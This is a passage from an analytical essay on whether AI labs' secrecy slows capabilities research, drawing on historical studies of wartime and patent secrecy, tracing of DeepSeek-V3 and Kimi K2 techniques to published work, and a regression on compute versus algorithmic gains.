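| λ is 0.8, so returns diminish less | 48% slower |
| Half of each rival's findings duplicate the lab's own | 27% slower |
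| λ is 0.25, so returns diminish more | 19% slower |
| *s* falls only to 0.7 | 13% slower |
| Four-fifths of progress comes from more compute, which secrecy doesn't affect | 7% slower |
| Secrecy leads each lab to do twice as much research | 6% slower |
| Secrecy leads each lab to do three times as much research | 15% faster |

Secrecy slows AI progress a lot only if nearly all the major labs stop sharing, little leaks, and rivals have ideas that a lab wouldn't soon find for itself. The slowdown is larger still if progress depends on several ideas that no single lab is likely to find. The objection depends on most of these conditions holding.

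Secrecy slows progress only a little if secrets spread quickly or if labs advance mostly by using more compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most frontier gains to training compute, which, if correct, suggests a small slowdown. The slowdown is also small for a lab that stops publishing while the rest continue, or for one that does most of the field's research itself.

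Secrecy speeds up progress only if it leads labs to do much more research than they would if they shared. In the example, every lab would have to do more than 2.3 times as much. Fear of copying could produce such a difference if copying were cheap and quick, and so could a race like the one Gan models. The difference is less likely under Bessen and Maskin's conditions, because a firm that keeps a good share of the profits after rivals copy it has less reason to cut its research when it shares.

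## What happened in other fields when research was kept secret

How much secrecy slows AI research depends partly on how much a lab loses when it can no longer read its rivals' findings. Nobody has measured this inside AI labs, but economists have estimated similar losses in other fields. They can't simply compare secret research with open research, because people tend to hide the work that matters most. Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that inventions the US government kept secret during the Second World War later received over 50% more patent citations than typical inventions of the same type and year. They were cited more because officials had picked out the important ones. The more convincing studies use cases in which a war, a law or a contract changed researchers' access for reasons that had little to do with how good the research was.

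### Scientists cut off from the best foreign work

When the First World War broke out in 1914, scientists split into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies as a punishment, so the split lasted until about 1926.

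Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on the other camp's best research before World War I with scientists who had relied on research from their own country. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work much more than American biologists had. After 1914, the number of papers the biochemists published each year fell by about 30% relative to the biologists. The result held after accounting for anything that affected a whole field within one camp in a given year, and after excluding chemists, who did most of the weapons work.

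Scientists seem to have stopped citing new enemy research because they didn't know about it. Citations to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home, while citations to the enemy's pre-war papers didn't fall disproportionately. Hostility could have produced some of the same patterns, since a French chemist might have read a German paper and refused to cite it, but it would probably have reduced citations to pre-war papers too.

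Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%, and above-median scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much as the rest in absolute terms. AI labs' secrecy could therefore do harm even though most AI papers still come out, because the few papers the labs withhold are probably the ones that other strong researchers would use most.

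Each camp withheld its research from the other, so followers on both sides lost out. The 30% is the average gap between two groups of scientists in the years after 1914, so it doesn't mean that total scientific output fell by 30%.

### Restrictions short of secrecy

Researchers can also lose a lot when they know something exists but can't use it freely. In 2001 Celera, a private company, released a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the publicly funded Human Genome Project had not sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them in non-commercial research. But Celera banned redistribution and made companies negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

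Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that researchers had sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had sequenced genes with known medical value first. So Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The number of earlier papers about a gene didn't predict which group it fell into, which makes this comparison much fairer.

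Within about a year, scientists were publishing papers on the later-released genes at about the same rate as on the earlier ones. But the number of later-released genes linked to a disease or other trait stayed roughly a year behind and hadn't caught up by 2009. The spillover model predicts the same pattern for AI labs, which would return to their old speed without making up the lost time. Across all of Williams's tests, Celera's restrictions reduced follow-on research and the development of diagnostic tests by 20 to 30%.

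Researchers who would have built on Celera's genes lost out, but it's less clear how much the field lost overall. Some of them may have switched to other genes, so research on those genes would have gained. Celera's arrival may also have sped up the whole sequencing effort. The public project had aimed to finish in 2005, but after Celera launched in 1998 it moved the date to 2003, which many observers credited to the competition. If firms like Celera enter only because they expect to restrict access, then the restrictions delayed work on genes that might have been sequenced later without those firms.

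DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of engineering mice for research. Onco makes mice prone to cancer and other diseases, and Cre-Lox switches off genes in particular tissues. To use these mice legally, a laboratory had to report its progress to DuPont every year, limit sharing with colleagues and promise DuPont a cut of any commercial product. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that removed these terms for academics.

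*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a new research mouse. About a tenth described Onco or Cre-Lox mice. The rest described mice that had always been openly available, and served as the comparison. After the agreements, citations to the papers on the newly freed mice rose. Williams, citing an earlier draft, puts the increase at 20 to 40%. Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited the paper on that mouse before, and many of their papers took up subjects that nobody had previously linked to the mouse.

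DuPont's terms had therefore mainly held back newcomers for most of the 1990s. Murray and colleagues expected the benefits of openness to last, since new lines of research take years to mature. Openness also doesn't seem to have weakened the incentive to make new mice. In the 2016 version of their paper, they found that scientists created no fewer new mice after the agreements.

Both cases resemble an AI lab that sells access to its model but won't release the weights, because neither Celera nor DuPont was keeping a method secret. They are better evidence about outside researchers who need the model than about rival labs that want to know how to build one.

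### What the holder of the secret loses

According to the objection, labs that stopped publishing slowed themselves down. Of the studies here, Gross's looks most directly at what happens to the holder of a secret. Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. In fields such as radar and synthetic rubber, the orders covered more than half of the applications in the peak year. An inventor who received an order couldn't get a patent, couldn't tell anyone about the invention without permission and couldn't appeal. The office lifted almost all the orders on 30 November 1945.

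Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that the patent office had made secret. For every extra 10 percentage points in a given area of technology, a firm's chance of patenting in that area at all fell by 2.7 percentage points in the late 1940s, relative to the early 1930s. The drop was still about 2.5 points in the late 1950s. The initial drop was more than twice as large for small firms, while the estimate for large firms was too noisy to distinguish from zero. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, though Gross thinks large firms would have reacted more strongly if that were the main explanation.

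The secrecy orders hurt firms by taking away their patents and often their sales, a harm that mostly doesn't apply to AI labs. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues of 1944 and 1946, compared with about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents. A lab that chooses to hide its training method still sells the model, so we can learn little from Gross's figures about whether hiding the method slowed the lab.

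Gross's evidence on followers is more useful. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, compared with less than a year for one filed in 1945. Among firms without government war-research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited at all, after allowing for differences between technologies and years. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. The gap came from follow-on inventions three or four years after the original and then faded, so followers lost a generation of inventions, but the ideas weren't permanently suppressed. It is unclear whether the field as a whole slowed down, since the most heavily censored technologies grew quickly both before and after the war.

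The best evidence on secrecy that firms choose comes from a change in US patent law. Before 2000, an inventor could keep a US application secret until the Patent Office granted it, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required most applications to be published after 18 months. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) studied 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003, each with a "twin" application for the same invention in Europe, where publication at 18 months was already the rule. The twins show what would have happened without the change.

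After the new rule, US patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years than the comparison with their twins would predict, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. Near-identical patents became less common, which suggests that firms wasted less effort on inventions a rival had already made. The law gave followers the information one and a half to two years earlier, so the old secrecy had held them back by roughly that long. The effects were larger in fields where more applicants used a loophole to avoid early publication. If the same applies to AI, where labs clearly value secrecy, it could hold followers back more than average.

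Patent holders seem to have done well too. Firms spent about 4% more on research for every 16 months by which the law sped up publication in their fields, although 26 Nobel laureates had warned the US Senate before it passed that early publication would harm inventors. Early publication can also help a firm find customers for an invention. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical firms licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner under the new rule.

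The firms in Hegde and colleagues' study could still get a patent, and the law let them claim royalties from anyone who used a published invention while the patent was pending. A lab that publishes a training method usually has no such protection, so the study doesn't show that AI labs would also invest more if they published.

### How far the results carry over to AI labs

The First World War is the closest match to the frontier labs' situation, because each side withheld its best work from the other. But unlike a scientist cut off from German papers in 1916, an AI lab can often make up for a missing method by buying more computing power. If a rival's secret method reaches some level of performance with 20% less computation, a lab without the method can reach the same level by using 25% more. If the lab's computing power grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year,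 it will have that much extra in about ten weeks.

Extra computation can replace a secret method that saves computation, but not one that lets a model do something no affordable amount of extra computation would achieve. It also doesn't help anyone who can't buy the chips. Mouse geneticists could similarly engineer their own mouse, but this took at least 18 months and might still have infringed DuPont's patents.

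AI secrets also leak more easily than wartime inventions did. During the Second World War, an inventor who broke a secrecy order risked two years in prison, and the threat seems to have worked. New technical terms from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only in 1945, when the government began lifting the orders in large numbers. AI researchers often move between competing companies, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. New recruits can't legally bring documents with them, but they remember which experiments failed.

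The wartime orders also kept many inventions off the market, whereas rivals can test an AI lab's chatbot on the day it comes out. For these reasons, a 30% loss looks too high for a frontier lab that hires from its rivals and has plenty of chips, but it could be about right for a university group that used to depend on the labs' papers.

AI secrets don't last long, but the delays they cause can add up. Williams found that one extra year of restriction set research back by about a year, with no sign that researchers later made up the time. If a six-month secret delays followers by six months, the total delay depends on how often labs need each other's results. Suppose a line of research takes four advances, each from a different lab, and each lab keeps its advance secret for six months. The last advance comes 18 months late, because three of the labs each have to wait six months for the previous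 result. If a single lab can make all four advances, secrecy doesn't delay it. Large labs that do most of their own research are closer to the single-lab case, and small labs are closer to the four-lab case.

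## How much of a current model's design came from published work

How much a lab loses when its rivals stop publishing depends on how much of its own model came from other people. One way to find out is to trace each part of a recent model to its source, which is only possible if the developer has explained how it built the model. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese labs that release their weights, explain this in detail. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives sources for most of the main components of a model that performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best closed models of that year.

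### The parts of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 61 in DeepSeek-V3. In each layer, every token first draws information from the tokens before it, which is called attention. Then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

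Residual connections add each layer's input to its output. The layer then only has to learn a correction, and information from the first layers reaches the last. Microsoft researchers published the idea in 2015 for image recognition. The transformer's designers included it in 2017, so DeepSeek inherited it along with the transformer.

Attention on its own ignores word order. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues published in 2021, add this information by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The model rotates the vectors for a token at position *m* by an angle *mθ* and those for a token at position *n* by *nθ*, so position affects their comparison only through (*m* − *n*)*θ*, which reflects how far apart the tokens are. Meta's Llama and Google's PaLM used RoPE before DeepSeek-V3 did.

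Mixture of experts splits the feed-forward step into many small expert networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so a model can hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token. In most layers, DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token and adds one expert that all tokens share, so it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Google researchers applied the method to language models in 2017 and scaled it up a few years later in GShard. They also described its main weakness, that the model may learn to send almost every token to a few experts. The usual remedy penalises uneven loads during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a routing bias, which it lowers after a training step if the expert was overloaded and raises if it was underused. It published that method too, in August 2024.

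FlashAttention, which American academics published in 2022, speeds up attention by doing the same calculation in an order that moves less data between a chip's fast and slow memory. Because the result is the same, a lab can adopt the method without an expensive training run to check that the model still learns. Meta drew on it for the attention code in its Llama models. By the following year it was so common that Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, left a rival to their own method out of their experiments partly because it didn't work with FlashAttention's second version.

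Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025) illustrates how much a competitor can take from a document like DeepSeek's. The model came out seven months after DeepSeek-V3, with the same number of layers, the same layer width and the same method of compressing what attention has to store. Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, from 128 to 64. Its tests had shown that doubling the heads reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2%, while running the model on long documents took 83% more computation. Moonshot tested these changes itself, but it started from a layout that DeepSeek had already made to work at full scale.

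### An optimiser from a blog post

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, which two academics in Germany published in 2017. AdamW sets the size of each parameter's change separately, while Muon, a newer optimiser, works on a whole matrix of parameters at a time. The raw update to a matrix is usually large in a few directions and small in the rest, and Muon rescales it to be about the same size in every direction. In matrix terms, it replaces the update *UΣVᵀ* with *UVᵀ*, which drops the unequal sizes in *Σ*.

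Keller Jordan and six colleagues described the Muon optimizer in a 2024 blog post. Moonshot then tried it on larger models, with two adjustments, and it clearly beat AdamW for the same model size and computation. When Moonshot scaled up to a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the scores that determine how much one token draws on another passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head after every update and shrinks some of that head's parameters if the score is above a limit. With the limit at 100, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the training error.

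Other developers soon used both the blog post and the fix. DeepSeek switched to Muon for most of its next big model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits Jordan's post and Moonshot's adjustments. DeepSeek left out QK-Clip because V4's attention already limits the scores. The developers of Motif 3, a model from August 2026, adopted both Muon and QK-Clip (*Motif 3*, 2026).

Muon also shows why reading about an idea isn't always enough to use it. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a version that needs less compute, attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck. Older releases of PyTorch and Megatron-LM, free software that many labs train with, happened to store the optimiser's data in a way that suited Muon, and newer releases don't. Kimi K2's many small experts also kept most of the matrices small, so the rescaling took little compute. A lab with a different design would have had to do more work to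 use Muon.

### From Reddit to DeepSeek-V3

One technique in both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 began with hobbyists. RoPE turns different parts of a vector at different speeds. In a vector of *D* numbers, pair *d* completes a full turn every

λ = 2π × 10,000^(2*d*/*D*) tokens,

so the fastest pair takes about 6 tokens and the slowest about 60,000. If a developer trains a model only on passages of up to 4,000 tokens, the model never learns to handle the angles that arise at position 20,000, and its output breaks down there.

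In 2023 a hobbyist who posted as kaiokendev and a team at Meta proposed the same remedy at about the same time. They squeezed the positions together, so that a text *s* times longer covered only the angles the model already handled, and then trained the model briefly on long texts. Squeezing makes it harder for the model to tell neighbouring tokens apart. With *s* = 8, the fastest pair turns about 7 degrees per token instead of 57.

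A Reddit user called bloc97 suggested raising the constant 10,000 instead. The fastest pair then still takes 6 tokens to turn, but the other pairs turn more slowly than before, and the slowest pairs change the most. Another user, emozilla, made the adjustment grow with the length of the text. By September 2023, Meta had used bloc97's method in its programming model, Code Llama, with a constant of 1 million. The Chinese company Alibaba had by then used emozilla's method in Qwen 7B.

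The two Reddit users were Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, a group that works on open models. Their YaRN paper, written with two co-authors, combined and improved the methods. YaRN leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, fully stretches those too slow to complete a turn within the model's training length, and blends the two treatments for pairs in between. It also sharpens attention slightly, by a factor that depends on 0.1 × ln(*s*) + 1. Peng and colleagues used it to extend Llama 2 from 4,000 tokens to 64,000 in 400 training steps, and to 128,000 with 200 more.

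DeepSeek used YaRN to extend DeepSeek-V3's context window from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. It used the same sharpening formula and the two thresholds that Peng and colleagues had recommended for Llama models, 1 and 32. The extension took about 4% of the model's training chip-hours. Moonshot also used YaRN to extend Kimi K2's context window to 128,000 tokens.

The labs might well have developed these methods without the Reddit posts. Two groups came up with squeezing at about the same time, and Meta may have found the larger constant independently, since it gave the method a different name. Without the posts, long-context models would probably have come a little later.

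### What 36 techniques cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces techniques more systematically. It catalogues those used in pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, chose these two because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. The catalogue also covers the earlier models they were based on, and it includes techniques that the developers cited as the inspiration for something they used.

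The catalogue lists 36 techniques. DeepSeek-V3 uses 17 of them, of which DeepSeek developed five and others developed 12. Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own work, which would make the outside share look too small. The catalogue also leaves out YaRN, although DeepSeek used it. It credits the larger RoPE constant to a Meta paper from September 2023, which came out after bloc97's post. A search that follows formal citations can easily miss work that began on a forum.

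For each technique, Barnett added up the computation used in all the original paper's experiments, including those that tested the method with parts removed. The table gives some of the results. The last column converts them into time on one H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI, running at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chip runs slower than this in real training.

| Technique | Published | Operations | Time on one H100 |
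|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | August 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 hours |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 11 hours |
| Rotary position embeddings | February 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 27 hours |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 7 days |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.8 years |
| Multi-token prediction (trains the model to predict several tokens ahead) | April 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 12 years |

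Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation or otherwise needed no long training run. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, a 2021 method for splitting training across chips briefly used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

Barnett doubts that government caps on computation would, by themselves, dramatically slow this kind of research. A cap equal to the computation that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, and so would a cap of eight H100s.

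These figures also suggest that outsiders could have produced many of the ideas in today's models if they had thought of them, since a university group can afford a week on one chip. But most of the techniques that needed little computation are old. Of the 22 from before OpenAI's GPT-4 report in March 2023, 15 took less than 10²¹ operations, or about 12 days on one H100, compared with only three of the 14 later ones. Among techniques that needed substantial computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical technique of this kind in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations, or 12 days on a thousand H100s.

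The estimates could be too low because they leave out failed experiments and the larger tests that often follow a first paper. They could also be too high, because researchers with less computation would probably have found ways to test their ideas that used less of it.

Outsiders can probably still come up with useful ideas, but they increasingly depend on a large lab to find out whether an idea works at full scale. Moonshot ran the large tests of Muon and published both the problem it found and the fix. If it hadn't published them, Jordan and the developers of Motif 3 might not have known that the attention scores needed fixing. So a lab's secrecy can make outside research less useful to everyone, including the lab, even though the lab can still read all of it. The catalogue doesn't measure that loss.

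### Techniques that tracing misses

Barnett left out closed models because their developers don't say what is in them. The search also starts from published reports and follows their citations, so every technique it finds is public. Suppose a lab built a model from 30 published techniques and 10 secret ones, and published a report that cited the 30. The search would find only those 30, the same result as if the lab had used no secret techniques. Tracing can show that current models contain a lot of published work, but not what share of a closed model's design came from it.

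Even the open developers withhold details, especially about data. The DeepSeek-V3 report covers the model's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text in a few paragraphs, which mention more mathematics, code and languages and less repetition. A rival couldn't rebuild the dataset from that description. Moonshot described one useful technique in some detail. Kimi K2 answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly after training on ten different rewrites of encyclopedia text produced by a language model, against 23.8% after training on the original text ten times. But Moonshot released the model and not the text. Only four of Barnett's 36 techniques concern data or tokens, which may be partly because developers choose to write less about those subjects.

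Failed experiments are harder still to trace. DeepSeek estimated that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, but that figure excludes its earlier research and test runs. A competitor that reads the model's technical report learns what worked, but only occasionally what DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

The catalogue also leaves out the training done after pre-training, which turned text predictors into chatbots and then into reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering.

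### Old papers and new ones

The transformer, residual connections, mixture of experts and RoPE were all published before the leading labs stopped sharing their recipes. They support the first step of the objection, that capabilities research advanced through open work, but they are too old to show that a lab today needs new papers.

The 14 later techniques in Barnett's catalogue are better evidence. Meta and DeepSeek developed eight of them for their own models and would have had those without publishing anything. The other six came from outside the company that used them. One was multi-token prediction, which Meta researchers published in April 2024 and DeepSeek adapted for DeepSeek-V3 by that December. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion parameters, the method raised the share of programming problems solved on one benchmark from 44.5% to 53.7% but slightly lowered the score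 on a test of general knowledge. Meta's paper helped DeepSeek, though DeepSeek might have thought of the method anyway.

Developers who still publish continue to borrow from each other. DeepSeek-V4 replaces ordinary residual connections with a version of Hyper-Connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed. Hyper-Connections run several parallel streams of information between layers and mix them with a matrix. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If each mixing step amplified the signal by 5%, the signal would be almost 19 times as strong after 60 layers. DeepSeek therefore allowed only mixing matrices with no negative entries, whose rows and columns each add up to 1, because these can't amplify the signal.

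Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, uses an attention method that extends a published design called Gated DeltaNet, according to *Kimi Linear*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the model's mixture of experts is essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to Moonshot's abstract for *Kimi K3* (2026), the new design, better data and better training recipes together made the model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. In November Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, an update in which 24 of the 93 layers use a DeepSeek method that attends to at most 2,048 selected tokens instead of the whole text. Kimi K3 has no rotary embeddings, so even a technique that nearly everyone used can go out of date within a few years.

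These developers all release their weights and describe their methods, so this is evidence that open labs benefit from each other's new work. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because nobody outside those companies knows how much of this work they use.

Some information still flows from the closed labs to the open ones. DeepSeek-V4 uses a trick called attention sink, which lets an attention head draw on almost nothing when no earlier token is useful. DeepSeek credits a 2025 OpenAI publication for it, as well as earlier work by Xiao and colleagues. The open labs publish far more, and as long as they do, a closed lab is in much the same position as the first lab to withdraw in the five-lab model, which loses almost nothing.

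## Compute and ideas as sources of frontier gains

A lab can improve its next model by using more computation to train it or by finding better ways to train it. When rivals stop publishing, the lab loses access to their methods but keeps its own computing power. If most progress at the frontier comes from extra computation, secrecy therefore slows capabilities research only a little. In the five-lab example, the slowdown shrinks from 34% to 7% if four-fifths of progress comes from more compute.

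In the most detailed statistical study, compute accounts for nearly all frontier gains up to early 2025. In December 2026 Anthropic, which can see its own training runs, attributed most frontier gains to algorithms.

### A regression on 809 models

The statistical study is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a leaderboard that Hugging Face ran. The researchers collected each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

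ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* × log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + residual

Here *y* is the model's score as a fraction, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The researchers use log odds because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%.

*C* is training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so training it took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The estimated *β* of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

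The period term is the same for every developer and captures methods the whole field adopted. Dividing it by *β* and raising 10 to the result converts it into compute. For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, this gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A model from the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a model from the last period to get the same score. All of this gain had already appeared by the middle period. That could mean the field stopped gaining from shared ideas after the labs stopped publishing, but the evidence is weak because the margins of error span a factor of two or more.

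The developer term measures how much better a company's models score than those of small developers, given the same compute and period. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Mertens and his co-authors call this advantage "secret sauce", but the term includes anything a company does differently, such as using better data, even if the company publishes its method.

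The residual is what remains for each model, and it varies widely even within one company. A model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same 211 base models, so part of this spread reflects later adjustments rather than original training.

The table breaks down the change in log-odds for two comparisons. The first is from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The second is between small models that scored at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

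| Source of the change | Best models (30.2% to 84.6%) | Small models (16.6% to 18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Residual | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best model's compute rose about 5,000-fold. According to the equation, that increase alone would have raised Llama 2's score from 30% to about 89%, and shared progress alone would have raised it to 47%. The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which is the basis for their headline figure of 80 to 90% at the frontier.

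Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the drop. Developers of smaller models seemed to have larger efficiency advantages, though the pattern wasn't statistically significant.

The regression is least informative about the labs whose secrecy matters most. OpenAI's developer term corresponds to roughly a tenfold advantage, but the margin of error runs from a disadvantage to a several-hundredfold advantage. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. Any of these labs could have a large secret advantage that doesn't show up clearly in these data.

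### Anthropic's opposite account

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that reach a given performance with less training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes reinforcement learning after pre-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

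Mertens and his co-authors put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 40 times Anthropic's line of 10²⁶. If that estimate is right, Anthropic surpassed GPT-4.5 in under two years with less than a fortieth of its training compute. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

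Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much the algorithms contributed. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say which new algorithms each Claude model used or how much each one helped. The announcement also supports Anthropic's argument that lawmakers should lower the amount of training compute at which AI safety laws apply from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

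On the other hand, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers and accepts that the disclosure hurts the company competitively. The compute figures are therefore fairly credible. McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its experience may not apply to them.

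Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it values its methods highly. The evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Redaction has little downside for a company, though, so Anthropic might also redact information of modest value.

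### Reasoning models, compute estimates and a single test

Part of the conflict comes from which models count as the frontier. Mertens and his co-authors left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the computation these models use while answering. Kaplan's article shows why this matters by comparing OpenAI's models on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article.

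| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 is the best model in the regression's last period only because the data exclude o1, an earlier OpenAI model that scored higher on this scale. The gains from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 came mostly from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, but a lab has to know how to do it before the compute helps. When the MIT researchers added the ten reasoning models, scale explained less of the frontier progress, although compute was still the largest factor.

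The two accounts also cover different years. The regression stops in March 2025, while *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Compute could have accounted for most of the gains in the earlier period and algorithms for most of them in the later one.

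The MIT researchers had to rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for the training compute of 16 closed models. Anthropic says outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute. After Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7, the company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Mollick's account.

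If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute that the researchers assumed, compute would have increased 500-fold since Llama 2 and would still account for most of the 2.5-point gain (2.1 points instead of 2.9). The researchers also found that scale remained dominant when they dropped all 16 models.

The choice of slope makes a bigger difference. When the researchers ran the regression on only the 61 larger models from major developers, *β* fell from 0.79 to 0.47, which means that extra compute produced much smaller gains. With that slope, a 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gain. If GPT-4.5's compute was also a tenth of the estimate, it accounts for 1.3 points, or about half. Sixty-one models are too few to settle the slope, but the calculation suggests that 80 to 90% is near the top of the plausible range.

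MMLU-Pro may also favour big models, because it rewards broad knowledge, which models gain from more training text and more parameters. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. When the MIT researchers repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, but compute still explained about three-quarters of frontier performance.

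### Ideas that pay off only at scale

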